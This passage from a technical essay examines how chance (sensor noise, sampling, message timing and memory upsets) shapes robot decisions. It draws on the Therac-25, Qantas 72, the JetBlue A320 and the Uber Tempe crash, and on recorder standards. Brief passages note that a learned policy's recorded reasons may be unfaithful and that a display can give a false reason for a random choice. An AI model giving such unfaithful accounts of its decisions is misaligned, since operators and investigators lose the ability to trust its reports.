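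None of the experiments with R5 or FAMILIAR put a fault in the robot's decision process and asked people to repair it. FAMILIAR's users did change what the robot would do, but they followed a tutorial that told them what to enter. The closest example comes from Wortham and colleagues, who had built R5 themselves and used the live trace to help find a fault that made it drive into obstacles.

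## Whether transparency reduces the risk from random influences

When R5 kept driving into obstacles, its designers could find the fault because it remained in the plan. A random influence may leave no fault to find. Suppose a stray reading turns the search robot back from a doorway, and the sensor works normally again a tenth of a second later. By the time the operator looks at the tablet, nothing in the controller is wrong.

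At best, transparency helps people locate a random influence, work out how often it matters, interrupt its effects, or repair the part of the controller that let it through. It doesn't remove the randomness itself, and how much it helps depends on where the randomness came from.

### Where chance enters

| Source | Example on the search robot | What a display or log would have to include |
|---|---|---|
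| Sensor noise | A distance reading shows a drop in a level floor | The reading itself, as well as the conclusion "drop detected" |
| Sampling | The policy draws random numbers and turns left instead of right | The random numbers, and how close the alternatives were |
| Message timing | "Door open" and "door closed" arrive in a different order from last time | The time at which each message arrived |
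| Memory fault | One stored digit changes, and a battery level of 67% becomes 3% | A count of the errors that the computer has detected |

Sensor noise matters most when a reading is close to a limit. Suppose the search robot turns back if the floor ahead seems more than 10 cm lower than the floor under its wheels, and its readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 cm. At a doorway with a 9 cm step down, about 16% of readings will exceed the limit. With a 7 cm step, only about one in 740 will. The message "drop detected" is the same in both cases, but from "step 9 cm, limit 10 cm" the operator could see that the decision could easily have gone the other way.

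In *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026) measured how much sampling can affect a robot's success. Policies that start from random noise normally draw new noise for each action. Patil and colleagues gave a policy one fixed list of noise values to reuse throughout the task. They tested 400 lists on a simulated arm that had to pick up a block, running each list from 50 starting positions. With the same network, the success rate ranged from about 5% to nearly 100% depending on the list.

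On a real robot arm, block picking succeeded in 80% of attempts with ordinary random noise and in 98% with the best fixed list of noise values found. With another list, it succeeded in only 2 of 50 attempts. An ordinary policy keeps drawing new noise, so good and bad draws partly cancel out and its results vary less from one run to the next. But an operator who could see the camera image, the instruction and every weight in the network would still not see the noise, which can determine whether the robot picks up the block.

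The best-known case of harm from timing involved the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. One of its faults appeared only if the operator corrected a typing mistake within about eight seconds, so a slow typist might never have come across it. During that time the software was still setting up the magnets and did not register the change. The screen showed "Malfunction 54", from which the operator could learn almost nothing. A hospital physicist and the operator eventually reproduced the fault by practising the same keystrokes until they were fast enough.

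Memory faults can come from outside the machine. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) explains that a single high-energy particle can change a 0 to a 1, or the reverse, in a computer's memory or processor. Engineers call this a single event upset. It is the suspected cause of an incident on 30 October 2025, when a JetBlue Airbus A320 suddenly pitched down while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air. The aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 people had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that republishes US accident records.

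Such upsets seem to be fairly common at that height, where there is less atmosphere to block the particles. During a solar storm the following month, they could reach around 60 an hour per gigabyte of aircraft memory, according to experts cited by SIDC, a Belgian space weather centre. At that rate, a program using one megabyte would have one about every 17 hours. The atmosphere shields a robot on the ground much better.

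Aircraft normally survive these faults because several computers do the same calculation and a vote settles the result. If each of three computers independently gives a wrong answer with probability p, the chance that at least two are wrong is:

3p² − 2p³

For p = 0.001, that is about 3 in a million. Daniels also worked on the landing gear software of the Airbus A380, which kept three copies of each critical value, one of them with every 0 and 1 reversed. If a particle damaged one copy, the program could restore it from the others.

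Daniels suspects that a recent update to the A320's flight control software added a function that the other computers did not check. Airlines have since gone back to the previous version.

### Randomness with a purpose

Engineers also put randomness into controllers deliberately. If two search robots meet in a narrow corridor and both back up for two seconds before trying again, they will keep meeting. A random waiting time lets one of them go first. Noise also helps a controller such as ACT-R/E learn.

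In a learned policy, the same noise can be both useful and harmful. Patil and colleagues examined a simulated task in which a robot had to reach a finish line without touching three rows of obstacles. The human demonstrators used two kinds of route. Random noise allowed the policy to reproduce both, but also led it to take routes that the demonstrations did not support.

An operator needs to know whether every action the robot could choose at random is acceptable. If a search robot picks at random between two unsearched rooms that are equally close, "chose room 12 at random" is a complete and faithful explanation. But if the random choice sometimes sends the robot under a loose ceiling, explaining the choice will not make it safe, and the engineer has to remove that option.

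Patil and colleagues fixed the noise, so their policy always gives the same action for the same input. They list this loss of variety as a limitation. A search robot with fixed noise might keep approaching a jammed door in the same unsuccessful way, when fresh noise might eventually lead it to try something that works. Engineers can evidently control this influence by trial and error without understanding it, since Patil and colleagues have no theory of why some lists of noise work so much better than others.

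### A detector that flickers

Suppose the search robot's camera software mistakes a level floor for a drop in 2% of frames. At 10 frames a second, the software makes about 12 mistakes a minute. If a single mistake stops the robot, it will struggle to get down a corridor.

A common remedy is to stop only when three frames in a row show a drop. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that three given frames are all wrong is:

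0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.000008

The camera takes 36,000 frames an hour, so this produces about 0.29 false stops an hour, or one every 3.5 hours.

The filter also delays the robot's response to a real drop. The third frame arrives 0.2 seconds after the first, and at 1 m/s the robot travels 20 cm in that time. If the detector also misses real drops in 2% of frames, at least one of the first three frames will miss the drop about 6% of the time, and the robot will take longer to stop.

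The operator can see the flicker only if the display shows the detector's reports before they are filtered. Each false report lasts a tenth of a second, so the display should also keep a short history. A strip covering the last 10 seconds would contain about two isolated marks. Chance is a reasonable explanation if the marks appear at the same rate wherever the robot goes, but if they bunch together whenever it faces a window, the cause is probably glare.

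Glare usually lasts for more than one frame, which is a serious problem for the filter. If the detector is still wrong in 2% of frames but its mistakes come in bursts of five frames, there are 2.4 bursts a minute, and every one passes the test of three frames in a row.

| | False stops without the filter | False stops with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | About 12 a minute | About one every 3.5 hours |
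| Bursts of five | 2.4 a minute | 2.4 a minute |

With the filter on, the robot stops about 500 times as often when the detector's mistakes come in bursts as when they are independent. A screen that showed "detector accuracy: 98%" would be correct in both cases and would give the operator no warning. The engineer could reject the bursts by requiring ten frames in a row, but the robot would then travel 90 cm between the first frame and the tenth.

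In October 2008, repeated data errors got past a filter on Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330. According to ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian investigators' final report, one of three units supplying flight data began sending false values, or spikes, while the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet. Two minutes later, the flight computers responded by pitching the aircraft nose-down, injuring at least 110 of the 303 passengers.

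According to FlightGlobal, the flight computers filtered the data by comparing the three units' readings of the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the readings differed sharply, the computers used the last valid value for 1.2 seconds instead. This handled a single spike very effectively, but if another spike arrived just after the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted it as valid.

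This was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours on that type of aircraft and the similar A340, according to Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive*. The investigators never found what triggered the spikes, but ATSB (2011) reports that Airbus redesigned the calculation so that false data from any one unit could no longer affect it.

Airbus could repair the filter without knowing the source of the spikes because people had written its rules and could work out how a spike had passed through. A learned policy might have no such rule to find. An engineer could retrain the policy on recordings that contained spikes, but would then have to test whether it had learned to ignore spikes in general or only the ones in the recordings.

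### Telling chance from a hidden cause

Suppose the search robot approaches the same doorway six times, and each time the tablet shows "floor clear, battery 60%, room unsearched". The robot enters four times and turns back twice. Since the displayed reasons were the same each time, the display must be leaving out something that affects the decision. That could be a random number or an ordinary cause that nobody thought to show, such as the angle of approach.

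An engineer can separate these possibilities by replaying a recording. Earlier replays removed a sound to test whether it had caused a turn. This time, the engineer changes nothing:

1. Feed the recorded inputs from one approach into a copy of the controller many times.
2. If the action varies, chance is affecting the decision inside the controller.
3. If the action stays the same, compare the recordings of approaches that ended differently, then change one input at a time to find which difference mattered.

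How often the copy turns back affects what the operator should do next. If it turns back in 30 of 100 replays, sending the robot in again will probably work. If it turns back in all of them, another attempt from the same position will probably fail too, and the operator should try a different approach or drive the robot in by remote control.

Replays can also put an upper limit on how often chance changes the robot's action. If 300 replays all give the same result, the engineer can be about 95% confident that chance changes the action in fewer than 1% of cases, by the same rule that sets the number of test doorways. This limit applies only to the recorded situation, because two actions might be much more evenly matched at the next doorway.

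This test can easily give a false result. Computers usually generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed. If every replay uses the recorded seed, the action may never vary, even if the policy depends heavily on chance. The engineer needs the original seed to reproduce what happened and new seeds to find other possible outcomes. Replays can also hide the effects of timing if the test software delivers the messages in the same order each time.

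Memory faults are too rare to show up in 300 replays. An engineer can deliberately change stored digits in the copy to see whether the controller would detect the damage, but this test does not measure how often such faults occur in practice.

The replay also covers only one decision at a time. Once the copy picks a different action, the recorded images no longer match what the robot would have seen, and the engineer needs a simulator to continue.

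### What looked like flicker in the Uber crash

A hidden cause can look like chance. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's records to reconstruct how its software had labelled her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
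|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
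| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

A rule in the software made each of these label changes much more harmful, though anyone watching them might have blamed a noisy sensor. Whenever an object received a new label, the software stopped using the record of where that object had been. It therefore treated a woman walking across the road as a series of new objects, many of them apparently stationary. It never labelled her as a pedestrian, and its design made no allowance for people who crossed away from a crosswalk.

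Investigators could see the car's labels and predictions together, so they could identify the rule that discarded an object's history when its label changed. Uber later changed the software to keep that history. If random sensor noise had been the cause, the obvious remedy would have been a less noisy sensor. Uber's cars had already driven that route about 50,000 times, but their good record had not exposed the problem.

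### What a recorder has to store

Investigators could reconstruct the Uber crash only because the car had saved so much data. In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot carry an event recorder, modelled on aircraft flight recorders. In Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017), Winfield argued that it should always be possible to find out why an autonomous system made a particular decision, and that running one without such a recorder should be illegal.

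The draft of the IEEE transparency standard turned this idea into levels for accident investigators. As Winfield and colleagues set them out, each level includes those below it:

| Level | What the robot or its designers must provide |
|---|---|
| 1 | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident, which investigators can play back |
| 2 | A log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs, with dates and times |
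| 3 | The same log in a standard format, with the robot's high-level decisions |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

Level 2 would be enough to discover that the search robot received nearly the same inputs on two approaches and acted differently. It would not be enough to explain the difference. For a full replay, the recorder would also have to store:

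- the seed or the random numbers themselves
- the order in which messages reached each part of the controller
- the contents of the controller's memory at the start of the recording
- the exact version of the software and the network
- a count of any memory errors that the computer detected

The random numbers take up little storage space. One policy that Patil and colleagues tested uses 1,600 of them for each batch of movements, or about 6 kilobytes at four bytes per number. An uncompressed camera image is usually many times larger.

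The order in which messages arrive is a random influence that is easy to overlook. Uber's software gave priority to the most recent detection of an object, so message order could in principle affect how it labeled the object. The NTSB did not blame timing for the crash, but a slight communication delay kept its investigators from determining whether the car had begun to slow down before the operator took the steering wheel.

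Level 4 is the hardest for designers to provide because, as Winfield and colleagues point out, it requires access to processes inside the controller that other software can't normally reach. For a learned policy, the recorded reason could also be unfaithful, like a written reasoning trace that doesn't determine the movement. If an investigator can have only the recorded reason or the inputs and random numbers, the inputs and random numbers are more useful because they make it possible to test any explanation later.

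A log also helps only if it reaches someone who will read it. The A380 landing gear software counted the memory errors it found, but Daniels, who helped write it, still wonders how often they happen in practice.

### Faults that are too fast for the operator

A recorder helps after an accident, but the search robot's operator can act before one if the chance influence lasts long enough. When false drops keep appearing on the strip, the operator has time to stop the robot, switch off the camera's drop warning and rely on the distance sensor. The spikes on Qantas 72 began two minutes before the aircraft dived. In principle, that is long enough for a crew to isolate a faulty unit, if the display shows clearly which one it is.

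The Uber car's labels for the pedestrian started changing more than five seconds before the crash, but its tablet displayed only the route and the car's movement. Adding the labels to the screen would probably not have saved her. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked back at the road only about a second before impact. An attentive operator could have seen the woman on the road without the labels, and the NTSB concluded that such an operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

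A warning sound might have worked better than a screen, but the software sounded one only 0.2 seconds before impact, a second after it had detected the emergency. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the car to hold back emergency braking for one second without alerting the operator. The three-frame filter involves the same trade-off, but here the car travelled about 19 metres during the delay.

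The JetBlue aircraft pitched down for only four or five seconds before its autopilot corrected this, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the BEA, the French air accident investigators. A pilot might have pulled the nose up in that time but could hardly have diagnosed a memory fault. Some passengers may have hit the ceiling before anyone could react.

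Faults this fast need an automatic guard, such as the simple backup controllers in Sha's Simplex design. The Uber car had a similar guard, Volvo's emergency braking, but it switched off whenever the car drove itself. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

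### Reasons given for accidents

Explanations can make it harder to recognise that a robot's choice was random. Suppose a policy is equally likely to turn the robot left or right, and a random number decides which. A separate program then looks for something to display and finds a faint noise on the left. It displays "Turning left: sound detected", which gives the operator a false reason for a random choice.

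Experts can disagree about reasons in the same way. After the JetBlue incident, Airbus (2025) announced that its analysis showed "intense solar radiation" might corrupt data needed by the flight controls. In its alert to airlines, Airbus identified the root cause as a vulnerability to solar flares and cosmic radiation, according to a working paper from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency. But the space weather expert Clive Dyer, quoted in Slashdot's *Was the Airbus A320 Recall Caused By Cosmic Rays?*, says solar radiation was unremarkable that day and suspects a cosmic ray from a distant exploded star. Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* reports that researchers are unsure whether the Sun was responsible.

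The US investigation was still open in May 2026, and its preliminary text describes the software design only as a possible contributing factor. Airbus's announcement described what radiation could do to the aircraft, and that description may be correct even if the Sun played no part in this incident. But an airline that read the announcement as an explanation of the incident might conclude that the old software was safe when the Sun was quiet. If Dyer is right, that would be a mistake, because cosmic rays arrive then too.

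University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025) calls the JetBlue incident "uncannily similar" to Qantas 72, but as far as anyone knows, the errors reached the flight controls differently. On the Qantas flight, they came in with the sensor data, whereas on the JetBlue flight they may have arisen in the flight control computer itself. A better sensor filter would have protected the Qantas aircraft but probably not the JetBlue one.

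An accurate display for a search robot would sometimes have to show that no reason decided the robot's choice. An engineer could have the robot run its policy with several different random seeds before each major choice and display the result, such as "Turning back. 6 of 10 samples favoured this." The operator would then know that the robot might well enter on the next attempt. This takes extra computing power and shows only how much the sampling affects the choice. It would not reveal that a false sensor reading had biased all ten samples the same way.

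### Fixed programs written by AI

Engineers could keep sampling out of the controller instead of displaying its effects. Rivelli (2025), in *A Soft Landing into the Singularity*, proposes this for critical social systems rather than for robots in particular. Rivelli points out that surgery and air traffic control already use checklists and fixed procedures because human performance varies. Language models also vary, since they usually pick each word by sampling, so Rivelli thinks it would be paradoxical to give them direct control of such systems.

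Under Rivelli's proposal, a language model writes a program with fixed rules. Experts test it, people decide whether to use it, and an ordinary computer runs it. The program must consist of small modules that engineers can test separately. The model must also explain what each module does and how it serves the whole system. Engineers should prove the most critical modules correct where they can and monitor the program while it runs.

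Rivelli acknowledges that a language model could make mistakes in the program. People can look for those mistakes before the program controls anything, as they can with the behaviour trees that language models write. A mistake in a fixed rule will also recur whenever the same conditions do, which makes faults on a search robot much easier to reproduce than with a policy that draws new random numbers each time.

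Rivelli also concedes that fixed programs can be surprising, as R5's plan was when two of its drives interfered with each other. Some very simple rules produce behaviour that nobody can predict except by running them. Rivelli recommends choosing programs that engineers have proved free of this problem and monitoring the others.

The proposal removes only one of the four sources of chance. Sensors would still be noisy, messages could arrive in a different order, and particles could strike the memory. The Qantas flight computers followed fixed rules, but false sensor readings made them pitch the aircraft down.

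Sampling is also fairly easy to remove without a readable program. An engineer can fix a learned policy's starting noise, as Patil and colleagues did, and get the same action from the same input. The stronger argument for Rivelli's approach is that people can read the rules, so if a false reading gets through, they have some chance of finding the rule that accepted it.

### Agreeing on how much a robot may vary

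According to ZDNet Korea, Federico Vicentini, who is in charge of product safety at the robot maker Boston Dynamics, said in a talk in Seoul in February 2026 that a humanoid's behaviour inevitably changes from moment to moment because its perception, decisions and movements are so complex. Vicentini wants manufacturers to limit this variation as far as possible and get everyone at a work site to understand and agree on the limits.

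Some actions should hardly vary. Vicentini said that a robot must stop or avoid people in a consistent way, and that it should not keep trying a task indefinitely, even if it might eventually succeed. Manufacturers should also tell customers about the risks that remain. Boston Dynamics sells robots and benefits if customers accept some unpredictability, but the aircraft incidents support the claim that even carefully engineered machines can't completely exclude chance.

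The agreed limits for the search robot might be that it stays within 30 cm of its planned path, stops at least 10 cm from any person, and tries a doorway no more than three times. An operator can check all of these without understanding the policy.

The limit on attempts would also help the operator recognise a hidden cause. If the robot turned back by chance 30% of the time, independently on each attempt, it would do so three times in a row in only 2.7% of cases. After a third failure, the operator should therefore look for whatever is keeping the robot out of the room instead of attributing the failures to chance.
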